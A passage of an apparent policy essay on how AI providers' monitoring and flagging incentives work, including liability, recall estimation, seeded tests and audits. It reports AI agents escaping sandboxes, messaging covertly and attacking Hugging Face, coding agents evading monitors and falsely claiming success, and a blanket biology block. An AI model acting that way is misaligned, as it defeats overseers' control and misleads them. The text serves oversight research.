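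Proof is difficult partly because the provider holds the evidence. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the government the shooter's ChatGPT conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A court can order a company to hand over records, but only after someone has found enough reason to sue.

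Liability also deters too little when the injurer can't pay for all the harm. Shavell analyzed this "judgment proof" problem in 1986. A company with $20 billion can lose no more than $20 billion, so a $100 billion disaster gives it the same incentive as a $20 billion one. In the worked example, if each miss has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the $100 billion disaster, society's expected loss per miss is $100,000, which justifies checking all traffic. The company's expected loss per miss is only $20,000, less than the $31,500 that each of the last few catches costs, so it checks only 10% of traffic.

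The biggest AI companies can afford to compensate the victims of most single incidents, so Shavell's argument applies to them mainly for catastrophes. For everyday scams and break-ins, it matters more that harm is hard to trace and prove. A small company running an open model on rented chips could be unable to pay for a much smaller accident.

Shavell also found that a negligence rule can work better than strict liability when injurers have limited assets, because a careful injurer owes nothing under a negligence rule. Suppose courts require an escalation rate of 10% and make a negligent provider pay for all five daily misses, including the two that a careful provider would also have let through. Moving to 10% costs $3,150 a day and removes the whole liability, so the provider saves money if it expects to lose more than $630 per miss. Under strict liability, it would still pay for two misses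 after moving, so it saves money only if it expects to lose more than $1,050 per miss. A provider that expects to lose only $500 per miss stays at 5.5% under either rule. Courts would also need to know that 10% was the right rate, and they might refuse to award damages for misses that more checking would not have prevented.

Insurers could give providers some of the missing incentive by charging less to those that check more, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. But they need reliable figures on what a provider checks and what it misses. Without them, insurance can make the problem worse, because the provider pays the same premium however little it checks. Companies that could not pay for a disaster also have less reason to insure against one, since some of the cover would pay for losses they would never have borne.

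Reputation has a similar weakness, because customers can react only to misses they hear about. It can also discourage a company from acting on a flag. People suing over Tumbler Ridge allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police about the shooter. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). If the allegation is true, concern for the company's image led it to do less. Calling the police would have drawn attention to ChatGPT immediately, whereas staying silent would have hurt the company only if an attack followed and someone found out about the flag.

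### When fear of blame leads to too much flagging

The same reasoning can make a provider too cautious. When a miss leads to a disaster, journalists and lawyers look for whoever set the threshold. The harm from false alarms is spread over thousands of users, most of whom never learn why they were refused. Doctors face a similar imbalance when they order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits.

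Suppose the provider expects each miss to cost it $10,000 in lawsuits and bad publicity, twice the actual harm, and bears none of the $1 cost of a false alarm. Expanding checks from 10% of traffic to all of it costs the provider only the compute, which is $9,000 per extra catch. That is less than the $10,000 it expects to lose from a miss, so it checks everything. This produces two more catches and 45,000 more false alarms a day. Including the cost to users, each extra catch costs $31,500 and prevents $5,000 of harm.

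A provider's disregard for harmless users can also offset its disregard for victims, because it flags more traffic when it doesn't bear the cost of false alarms. If it loses $500 per miss and nothing per false alarm, it will raise the share of traffic it flags from 5.5% to 10%, because each extra catch costs it $300. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the provider bore the full cost of false alarms. In practice, others bear some of that cost, such as a user's wasted afternoon or a delayed medical discovery, so the provider may flag too little by a smaller margin than the calculation implies, or flag too much.

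Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that people who can't predict how much care a court will require may take too much or too little. A little extra care can sharply reduce the chance of losing a lawsuit, which encourages them to take too much, but the chance of escaping liability altogether encourages them to take too little.

A provider can check too little and refuse too much at the same time. An accurate check takes time to develop and costs money to run, while blocking a whole subject is quick and puts most of the burden on users. Anthropic's near-total block on biology at the launch of Fable 5 put that burden on biologists. However, a provider with no fear of blame might have done the same if it placed a very high value on preventing a biological attack.

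### Flags that led to little action

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August in Raine v. OpenAI. They allege that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

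If the complaint is accurate, the cheap screen worked but the response was inadequate. The cost of compute would hardly have prevented another automated check, since checking all 377 messages at the worked example's price of 0.2 cents each would have cost about 75 cents.

Human review would have been far more expensive. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. Spending ten minutes on each would take 200,000 hours a week, the work of 5,000 full-time reviewers. An expense that large could influence a company's decision, but its size doesn't show that it influenced this one. The parents blame a launch rushed to get ahead of Google and a design that kept users engaged. Those claims are about competition, so they fit premise 3 better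 than they fit any claim about the price of checking.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then an educational assistant and five children at a school. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence, but it had not told the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting.

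Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province alleges that members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. OpenAI disputes the claim that its global affairs team put the company's image first.

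The cost of checking is unlikely to explain this case. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI's staff had already reviewed the user's activity and made a recommendation, so the expensive part was over. OpenAI still had to decide whether to report the user to the police, a decision with its own threshold and false alarms. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI was motivated by concern for its reputation, and neither their account nor OpenAI's denial mentions the cost of compute or review.

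The case does support premise 1. British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay toward a replacement school, mental health care and other costs the province says it has absorbed. If the province wins, OpenAI will bear more of the harm, and other providers will expect to bear more of it too.

It is harder to say what OpenAI should have done with the information it had in June 2025. Courts and newspapers examine only the flagged accounts whose users went on to commit violence. If one in 10,000 accounts flagged for violent conversations belonged to a future attacker, reporting them all would send the police to 9,999 other people for every attacker, including crime novelists and frightened teenagers. Reporting only the accounts that the safety team recommended reporting would affect far fewer people. To judge OpenAI's threshold, a court would need to know how often the team made such recommendations and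 how often they were right.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the Hugging Face case, outsiders know more about what the provider monitored. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. They found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

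OpenAI did not monitor these agents' reasoning during the evaluations involved in the incident, though a separate cybersecurity tool was monitoring the infrastructure. At the time, OpenAI was running chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works, on many of its largest training runs and on most internal use of coding agents.

OpenAI said it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, namely frontier training runs and internal use of its best models, because these could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It may have ranked another workload too low, in which an unreleased model tried to hack software. That work also seems risky, but OpenAI had tested the sandbox and expected it to contain the agents. They escaped through flaws that nobody had known about.

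The company also says it reduced safeguards in general so that it could fully test the models' hacking abilities. This makes sense for safeguards that intervene, since a classifier that blocks hacking would spoil the test. It is less convincing for the monitors, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not have changed the test results.

OpenAI doesn't attribute the gap to cost in either of its posts about the incident. Limits on compute or engineers' time probably had some influence, because a company has to rank its workloads only if it can't or won't monitor them all. But saving compute can't explain why OpenAI left out ChatGPT's standard instructions, which would have cost almost nothing to include. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with those instructions and the software that normally surrounds the model, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor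 of more than 100 in some tests.

OpenAI's own losses also suggest that not monitoring these evaluations was a mistake. Monitoring would have added perhaps a fifth to their compute, while the incident delayed some of the company's most important training for weeks. If OpenAI had expected anything like that delay, it would have had good reason to monitor the evaluations regardless of what happened to Hugging Face. Under-flagging in the strict sense means skipping a check that is worth running for society but not for the provider. This check may have been worth running for both, although that is much easier to see now than it was in June.

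The monitors also might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behavior, so the July version might have done worse. Staff would also still have had to respond to the page.

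OpenAI had not responded strongly enough to earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. On June 27 the cybersecurity tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded a shared software service and caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the service and restarted the tests, but the managers handling the outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, Axios notes, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post that they "should have".

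The incident involved both a gap in coverage and flags that people raised but failed to act on. More monitoring would have addressed the gap. OpenAI has since responded to the ignored flags with clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

Almost everything known about OpenAI's reasons comes from OpenAI. Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at the company studying the agents' behavior, but they did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, or set out to confirm the claims in its report. State attorneys general may learn more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and others have asked it to preserve internal documents, which could show whether anyone proposed monitoring these evaluations and what answer they got.

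### Why OpenAI widened its monitoring

After the incident, OpenAI required wider monitoring, which at first covered only its internal work. It extended the monitoring when it released Astra to customers in September, covering all tool-using inference in that deployment "with significant compute cost". By November it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

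OpenAI extended an expensive safeguard to paying customers' traffic while a major competitor was saying that it saw no need to slow down. This is the best evidence that providers don't always economize on checks. But the safeguard is a monitor that looks for misconduct by the model itself, and much of the harm from that falls on the customer, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to prevent it. The monitor could also catch an agent attacking a stranger, but OpenAI's willingness to pay for it is weak evidence of how much the company would spend to stop customers from defrauding strangers.

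The timing fits more than one explanation. OpenAI had learned that its models were more dangerous than it thought, which would lead any careful company to monitor more. It had also suffered heavy losses and public embarrassment, so another miss would hurt it more than before. Even a provider that cared only about its own losses would then widen its monitoring.

What OpenAI does once attention fades may help to separate these explanations. If it acted because it had learned more about the risk, it should keep the monitoring for as long as its models remain as capable and as prone to misbehave. If it acted mainly because of public pressure, it will be tempted to cut back after a quiet year or when a rival gains ground. The Next Web reported that Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

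## Estimating what the cheap screen misses

A provider needs to know how many harmful exchanges its cheap screen misses to judge whether it is checking too little. It can't learn this from its escalation and refusal rates. In the worked example, the provider escalates 5.5% of 10 million exchanges a day, catches 95 harmful ones and misses five. Suppose attackers find a wording that the screen scores as harmless, and 500 of these attacks a day replace harmless exchanges. The provider still escalates 5.5% of its traffic and refuses as many exchanges as before, but its recall has fallen from 95% to 16%.

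A low escalation rate can mean that the traffic is safe or that the threshold is lenient. A falling rate is also ambiguous, since users may have lost interest in dangerous subjects or attackers may have learned to disguise them.

### Recall from the first flag to the final action

For the safeguards to stop a harmful exchange, the cheap screen has to cover it and escalate it, the expensive check has to recognize it, and a program or a person then has to act. If harm is equally common in covered and uncovered traffic, the recall of the whole system is

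coverage × r1 × r2 × r3

where r1 is the share of harmful exchanges in the covered traffic that the screen escalates, r2 is the share of those that the expensive check flags, and r3 is the share of those flags that lead to a block or some other effective response.

With coverage of 90%, r1 of 95%, r2 of 90% and r3 of 80%, the system stops only 62% of harmful exchanges. A perfect expensive check would raise that to only 68%, because it never receives the exchanges the screen misses. For the same reason, the system's recall can't exceed the screen's.

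The formula is too optimistic if attackers look for traffic that nobody screens. Even with perfect recall on the traffic they covered, OpenAI's reasoning monitors would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because they didn't cover the evaluations it came from. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal for testing internal monitoring, therefore treats coverage and the ability to detect misconduct as separate claims.

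A provider also has to measure each step's share on the exchanges that the previous step passes on. OpenAI reported 96.0% and 83.8% for the two steps in ChatGPT agent, but multiplying these figures wouldn't give the system's recall because they come from different test sets.

Most of what a provider needs to calculate the screen's recall is already in its logs. *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (2014), a paper on detecting pedestrians in images, notes that recall depends on the detection threshold, the number of detections, the share of them that are correct and the number of misses. Of these, only the number of misses is unknown. The provider in the example can find its 95 catches by reviewing the roughly 2,850 exchanges that the expensive check blocks each day, but the five misses are among 9.45 million exchanges that nothing has examined closely.

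### Random samples of unescalated traffic

The obvious way to look for misses is to carefully review a random sample of unescalated exchanges. If a share p of the unescalated traffic is harmful, the chance that n random exchanges include no harmful ones is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a provider reviews n exchanges and finds none that are harmful, it can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

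When harm is rare, a sample with no harm found in it must be very large to be strong evidence that the screen misses little. The table applies the rule to the worked example, taking the 95 daily catches as known.

| Exchanges reviewed, none harmful | Upper bound on the miss rate | Upper bound on misses per day | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 2,835 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 284 | 25% |
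| 472,500 (5% of one day) | 1 in 157,500 | 60 | 61% |
| 2,835,000 (5% of six days) | 1 in 945,000 | 10 | 90% |

Even if a provider reviews 10,000 random exchanges and finds nothing wrong, its screen might still be missing nearly all the harm.

With five misses a day, each day's 5% sample has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of containing at least one. Over 30 days, the samples should contain seven or eight. If the provider found eight, it would estimate 5.3 misses a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 10.5. That puts recall between 90% and 98%, which is a useful estimate if attackers didn't change their methods during the month.

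Shorter samples give erratic estimates. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) considers a sample that contains one error on average. More than a third of the time it contains none, so the estimate is zero. About 26% of the time it contains at least two, so the estimate is at least twice the true number. In the worked example, the provider needs four days of 5% samples to expect one miss.

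One remedy is to choose a number of misses in advance and keep sampling until that many turn up, as the pedestrian study did. Finding ten misses would take about 40 days on average. That study also saved its human reviewers time by showing them many small image patches at once, which is harder to do with conversations.

Sampling works much better for common problems. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions from a public dataset and from the coding agents used at Transluce, a research group. Around 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, and around 2% contained severe misrepresentations of success, such as an agent falsely claiming that a review agent had approved its work. At that rate, a random sample of 150 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one case. At the miss rate in the worked example, a sample of 8,600 sessions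 would have only about a 1 in 220 chance of including one.

A random sample also reveals sudden, large failures quickly. If 500 disguised attacks a day were getting past the screen, a 5% sample would contain about 25 of them on the first day. But the provider would need weeks to tell a rate of three misses a day from six.

Sampling adds 472,500 checks a day, which cost $945 at 0.2 cents each and nearly double the $1,100 that the provider spends on checking escalated exchanges. For $900 in compute, the provider could instead lower the threshold to escalate 10% of traffic and catch three more harmful exchanges a day, whereas the sample contains one every four days. But without sampling, it wouldn't know that the lower threshold would catch three more. The sampled checks can also run at night, when accelerators are idle, and they don't have to block anyone. Sampling may deter some attackers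 if they know that any exchange might be checked.

### Mistakes by the reviewer

These calculations assume that the reviewer is always right. If it wrongly flagged one harmless exchange in 10,000, a fiftieth of the expensive check's rate in the worked example, it would still raise about 47 false flags a day in the 5% sample, or about 190 for every real miss.

If the provider counted all these flags as real misses, it would scale them up to about 950 misses a day and conclude that its recall was 9%. It could try subtracting the false flags it expected, but if it were wrong about the reviewer's error rate by just 1%, its estimate would shift by nine misses a day, almost twice the true number.

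Having people review each flag is safer. At ten minutes each, 47 flags a day would take one person about eight hours. Reading the whole sample, at a minute per exchange, would take nearly 1,000 full-time reviewers. So an automated system has to do most of the reviewing, and it must be far more accurate than the provider's check on live traffic.

This is feasible because a reviewer used only for measurement can be slow. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group that builds monitors for coding agents, points out that a system for labeling data can use much more time and compute than a deployed monitor. Such a system can combine many monitors, use tools to verify claims and check its conclusions in several steps.

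AI reviewers still make many mistakes. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarizes a study of AI models reading agents' logs. GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. Models caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, though all of those cases were synthetic. The article gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. A reviewer's ratio gets worse as the harm gets rarer, so a provider looking for one harmful exchange in two million would do very well to match that.

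Checking flagged exchanges reveals false flags, but harmful exchanges that the reviewer overlooks go uncounted, which makes the screen look better than it is. If the reviewer recognizes 80% of the screen's misses in its sample, the provider will underestimate them by a fifth. The error could be much larger if the reviewer and the screen tend to miss the same exchanges, for example because both were trained on examples generated from the same list of rules. An attack that calls reagents "food flavorings" might get past both. METR had a related worry when it used AI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to Hall and Thompson, the team finished with some doubt about whether its AI had truthfully reported what the other agents did.

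### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A provider can get more from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. In the worked example, the 450,000 exchanges scored just below the threshold contain three of the five daily misses. The 9 million exchanges with lower scores contain the other two. Instead of sampling 5% of everything, the provider could divide its 472,500 reviews like this:

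| | Just below the threshold | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per day | 450,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Misses per day | 3 | 2 |
| Share sampled | 20% | 4.25% |
| Misses expected in a 30-day sample | 18 | 2 or 3 |
| Misses that each one found represents | 5 | 23.5 |

The last row corrects for the uneven sampling. The provider checked one in five exchanges in the group sampled at 20%, so each miss found there counts as five. If it found 18 misses just below the threshold and three among the lower scores, it would estimate (18 × 5 + 3 × 23.5) / 30, or about 5.4 misses a day. If it treated all 21 misses as coming from a uniform 5% sample, it would estimate 14 a day.

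The standard error of the 30-day estimate falls from about 1.8 misses a day to 1.4. A plain random sample would need to cover about 8% of the unescalated traffic to match that.

Uneven sampling helps more when the provider is deciding whether to lower its threshold. Raising the escalation rate from 5.5% to 10% costs $3,150 a day including false alarms, so the cost of each extra catch depends on how many misses lie just below the threshold. The true cost is $1,050 per extra catch. A month of plain 5% sampling might find five misses just below the threshold, giving an estimate anywhere from about $400 to $2,900. Finding 18 with the uneven sample narrows the range to between $660 and $1,770.

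Content moderators face the same problem. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tests how best to estimate a filter's recall by grouping comments by a classifier's score and dividing a sample among the groups. The tests use a simple keyword filter and CivilComments, a large collection of online comments that people have labeled for toxicity. To simulate human review, each label stays hidden until the procedure selects that comment. The paper then uses the method to estimate recall for moderation on Reddit. Requests for help with weapons are much rarer than toxic comments, so a provider would need far larger samples to get the same precision.

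A provider can easily spend too many of its reviews just below the threshold. If it reviewed all 450,000 exchanges there each day, it would find all three misses among them, but it would have only 22,500 reviews left for the other 9 million exchanges. In about six months out of seven, those remaining reviews would find nothing, and the provider would estimate three misses a day when the true number is five. In the other month, they would find one miss, which would count as 400 because only one in 400 of those exchanges is reviewed, and the estimate would rise to about 16 a day.

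The method also relies on the screen's own scores to decide where to sample most heavily, so an attack that the screen confidently scores as harmless falls into the group sampled least. The cheap screen that Majhi and colleagues tested confidently scored most unfamiliar attacks as harmless. Weighting keeps the estimate correct on average as long as every exchange has a known, nonzero chance of selection, but the estimate is still imprecise when the sample contains almost no missed attacks.

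A provider can reduce its dependence on the screen by using another signal to choose the sample. The 2020 paper on rare errors uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to pick out likely errors, and then reweights the results. A provider could sample more exchanges whose embeddings resemble those of known attacks. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers on embeddings with reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating for safety. Methods like this can find many more problems than random sampling, but the provider can estimate the total only if it knows how likely each exchange was to be picked.

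Selective sampling can also do worse than random sampling, as it did in the pedestrian study with an older, weaker detector. The method favored varied examples and selected too many false positives, which made the detector look much less precise than it was.

### Seeded tests

A provider can avoid searching for rare attacks by writing its own and counting how many its safeguards catch. By the rule of three, if the safeguards catch all of 300 test attacks, the miss rate on attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. To show the same with real attacks at the prevalence in the worked example, the provider would have to find 300 of them among about 30 million exchanges.

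Apollo Research creates tests of this kind for monitors of coding agents. It inserts misconduct into real transcripts from production use and public datasets. The misconduct comes from a library of more than 40 detailed descriptions, some based on real incidents and others on behavior that researchers fear but may not have seen, such as an AI scheming against its developers. Since Apollo knows what it inserted, it has approximately correct labels without having to find the misconduct first.

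The test results apply only to the types of attack that someone thought to include. Suppose a provider's tests cover types that make up 80% of real misuse, and its screen catches 95% of those but only 30% of the rest. The tests will show recall of 95%, but recall on real misuse will be 82%. If attackers switch to types the tests leave out, real recall will drop toward 30% and the test results won't change. The provider can narrow this gap by writing new tests based on each miss it finds in its random samples.

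Even a familiar kind of attack may look different in a test than in real use. A line of malicious code inserted into an ordinary transcript can stand out, whereas an agent trying to sabotage a project might spread the damage over several harmless-looking steps. People writing test requests for a chatbot may also be less patient than a criminal who rewords a question 40 times.

Seeded tests are especially useful for measuring how reviewers handle flags, which a test of the classifiers alone can't show. A provider can slip test cases into the reviewers' queue without telling them, much as airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The number of test cases matters because people miss more when there is less to find. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image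 in 100 did. If half of a reviewer's queue consists of test attacks, the reviewer will probably catch a larger share of attacks than on an ordinary day.

### Measurements of internal monitoring

The most detailed public accounts of such measurements concern AI companies' own agents, not customers' exchanges. In its October 2026 description of its internal monitoring, OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. It also reportedly sends a random 5% of the activity that a layer doesn't flag to the next layer, though that figure is unconfirmed.

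A 5% sample could work better for internal agents than for customers' requests. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a random 5% sample of their transcripts would have covered around 35 agents. But a company can sample only the traffic that its monitoring covers, and OpenAI's reasoning monitors didn't cover those agents. The sample also wouldn't count misconduct that gets past both the cheap screen and the next layer.

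*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a fellowship study from the AI policy research organization GovAI, examined what companies publish about monitoring that reviews agents' actions afterwards. It found such information only from OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that they had not published enough for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works.

Both companies use seeded tests, which the study calls synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many reach a human reviewer. That number could be lower, because later filters can discard flagged transcripts. If monitors flagged 95% of the attacks and the filters then dropped a third of the flagged ones, about 63% of the attacks would reach a reviewer.

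OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. Biologists use a similar comparison to estimate animal populations, marking the animals they catch and then checking how many in a second catch are already marked. If employees and the monitor found misconduct independently, the share of the employees' cases that the monitor also caught would be a fair estimate of its recall. But that is unlikely because, as GovAI observes, employees may catch only obvious misbehavior, which is also the easiest for a monitor to detect. Even 100 matches out of 100 would show only that the monitor misses less than about 3% of the kind of misconduct that employees notice.

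GovAI recommends that companies report four measurements:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble what a real misaligned model would do, since the second and third measurements are informative only if the attacks are realistic.

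Multiplying the second and third measurements gives recall from the first flag to a reviewer's decision. If 90% of synthetic attacks reach reviewers and reviewers escalate 80% of those, the system catches 72%. A provider could calculate the same figures for customers' traffic, breaking coverage down by product and treating a block or a ban as the final action. None of the recommendations calls for a random sample of unflagged activity, so a company could follow them all and still not know about a kind of misconduct its test writers hadn't imagined.

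Detection time matters as a separate measure because recall counts a late catch the same as an early one. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models. A monitor that first flagged the intrusion on the ninth day would have had the same recall as one that flagged it within a minute.

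## How an outside auditor could verify the figures

A provider that measures its own misses, escalation rate or coverage can publish whatever numbers it likes, because it holds the traffic, sets the thresholds and writes the logs. In the worked example, it could pass an audit in March with an escalation rate of 5.5%, then raise the threshold in April, cutting the rate to 1% and missing 15 more harmful exchanges a day. It could also keep the lower threshold only for accounts it thought belonged to auditors.

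Volkswagen did something similar with cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the speed and length of the drive. The software ran the pollution controls in full only during a test, so on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

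Volkswagen's motive resembled the one for under-flagging. Running the emissions controls all the time would have made its cars more expensive or less pleasant to own, while the exhaust harmed everyone who breathed it. The cars kept passing laboratory tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, which didn't require Volkswagen's permission.

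Auditing an AI provider's safeguards is harder than testing a car. Researchers can take a car away and test it for weeks, but an AI model stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can change the safeguards for a single account in seconds. There is no public evidence that a provider has rigged its safeguards in this way.

### Test requests from ordinary-looking accounts

An auditor could test the safeguards in normal use by opening accounts that look like ordinary customers' and sending requests that the safeguards should stop. If the requests resembled real attacks, 300 of them would produce about 15 misses at an escalation rate of 5.5% and about 60 at a rate of 1%. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large.

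The test shows only how the safeguards treated those requests, from those accounts, on that day. When an attack gets through, the auditor can't tell whether the cheap screen or the expensive check missed it. The auditor also learns little about the escalation rate, because a harmless exchange gets the same answer whether or not the expensive check ran. An unusually slow reply might reveal that the check ran, but only if the provider holds replies until the check finishes.

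A provider has to recognize the test to defeat it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes "benchmark evasion", in which a company compares incoming requests with known test prompts, sends the matches to the model it advertises and answers everything else with a cheaper one. A provider could similarly lower its escalation threshold for matches. Auditors can write new prompts each time, but disguising their accounts is harder. Providers may tighten the safeguards on accounts that look risky, so an auditor who sends 300 attacks from one account mostly learns how the provider treats suspicious users.

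An auditor can avoid this by sending only one attack from each account, hidden among ordinary questions. If each account cost $20, 300 accounts would cost $6,000 per product, and the labor of making them look real would probably cost more than that. Testing the looser safeguards for verified customers would require a real institution behind each account. Attack requests also usually break the provider's terms of use, but the provider could promise not to punish registered auditors, without needing to know which accounts are theirs.

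### Tests for model substitution

Researchers have studied a related kind of cheating more closely, in which a company sells access to one model but secretly answers some requests with a cheaper one. In early work on detecting this, Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed version of the same model, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of two sets of replies also failed to detect the substitution when only 20% of the replies came from the compressed version.

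A newer test can detect lower rates. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, collect about 200 replies and run their own copy of the advertised model to see how surprising it finds each one. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Each reply gets the score

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest company may use unusual settings, which shift the scores of all its replies together. Mei and colleagues correct for this by adjusting temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's text is, until the scores center on zero. They then count the replies that still score above 3 and flag the company if there are more of them than an honest company would produce.

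This test was tried on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. No more than 6.9% of audits wrongly flagged any of the 26 ordinary honest services. When a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed almost completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

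Little of this applies to safeguards that users never see. The test requires the advertised model's weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret for their leading models, and it detects cheating only if the cheating changes the text. Secretly switching to a weaker model does change the text, so an auditor with the weights might detect hidden rerouting. But a check that clears an exchange doesn't change the reply, so an auditor can't tell from the text whether the check was skipped. In the worked example, this is true of more than 99.9% of exchanges.

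The statistical approach is more useful than the test itself. Thresholds can differ between products, accounts and times of day for legitimate reasons, so an auditor needs to know how much of this variation to expect before calling a difference suspicious.

### Rerunning the screen on past traffic

An auditor with access to records can test the escalation rate directly. At the end of each day, the provider publishes a hash of its records, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them. The records cover every exchange and include its text, the cheap screen's score and, if there was one, the expensive check's score. A public random number, generated after the hash is published, then determines which records the auditor opens. The auditor reruns the classifiers on those exchanges and compares the results with the recorded scores. The order matters because a provider that knew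 the selection before sealing the records could run the missing checks on just those exchanges.

Auditors can detect a secretly raised threshold with a small sample. If the provider claimed to escalate 5.5% of traffic but escalated only 1%, then 4.5% of all exchanges would score above the promised threshold without getting the expensive check. A sample of 100 records would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Judging whether the promised threshold is good enough is much harder, because estimating how many harmful exchanges the screen misses takes hundreds of thousands of reviews.

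The records need to contain numerical scores as well as verdicts, because a score with four decimal places is much harder to guess than a verdict. In the worked example, the expensive check clears about 99.5% of the exchanges it receives, so a provider that skipped it and wrote "cleared" every time would nearly always be right. An auditor would have to rerun about 600 of the skipped checks to have a 95% chance of finding one that should have led to a block.

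Reruns don't always reproduce a result exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same model can give different outputs on different GPUs, even with the same input and random seed. Cai and colleagues compared replies from several commercial services with those from their own copies of the models on 100 questions, and no pair matched exactly. *DiFR* (2025) compares each token with a trusted copy's predictions and tests whether ordinary numerical noise could explain the differences. *EigenAI* (2026) tries to remove the noise by fixing the software, chip type and every setting, so that anyone who disputes a result can have it rerun exactly. For a single risk score, an auditor may only need to allow a small margin and ignore exchanges that fall within it.

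If the cheap screen is an activation probe, checking its results means rerunning each sampled exchange through the model that wrote the answer, probably on the provider's own machines. Rerunning 1,000 exchanges a day would cover only one in 10,000, so most of the cost would be staff and secure premises rather than computing.

A provider could defeat the method by leaving some exchanges out of the sealed records. To look for gaps, the auditor can send ordinary requests from accounts not known to be the auditor's, then ask the provider to show where each one appears in the records. If 1% of exchanges were missing at random, 300 planted requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing exchange. Planting requests in every product also tests whether the records cover all of them.

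### Committing to a threshold

A cryptographic commitment lets a provider fix a threshold publicly without revealing it to attackers. The provider publishes a hash of the threshold, the classifier version and a long random number. An auditor who is later shown all three can hash them and check that the result matches the published hash. Without the random number, an attacker could hash every threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

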